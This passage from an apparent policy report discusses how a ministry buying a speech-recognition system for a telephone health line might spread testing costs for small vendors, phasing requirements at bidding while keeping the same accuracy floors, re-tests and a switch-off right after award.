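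These sums leave out the effect on vendors. If five bidders each had to pay for a full test, they would spend $50,000 in total, and four would get nothing for it. A large company could absorb the loss, but a local start-up with the best Maithili recogniser might not bid. The ministry would then have fewer products to choose from, and might end up with one that works less well for the callers the worst-subgroup result is supposed to protect.

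Small vendors therefore have a reasonable case for lighter duties at the bidding stage. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, asked GSA for a phased timetable, and a ministry could phase in its requirements too. In the first round, it might accept whatever evidence each bidder has, as long as the bidder states the release and the number of cases. It might also pay the $20,000 to test two finalists itself, so that small vendors would pay nothing for the tests.

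The case for giving a small vendor lighter duties is much weaker once it has won the contract, because a wrong answer puts callers at the same risk whatever the vendor's size. A small vendor may need help to pay for re-tests, and the ministry can include that cost in the price, but the vendor should face the same floors. For small purchases and purchases under framework agreements, the Open Contracting Partnership suggests concentrating on essential checks. For a telephone health line, those should include at least the exact version, a test on the buyer's own calls and the right to switch the line off.
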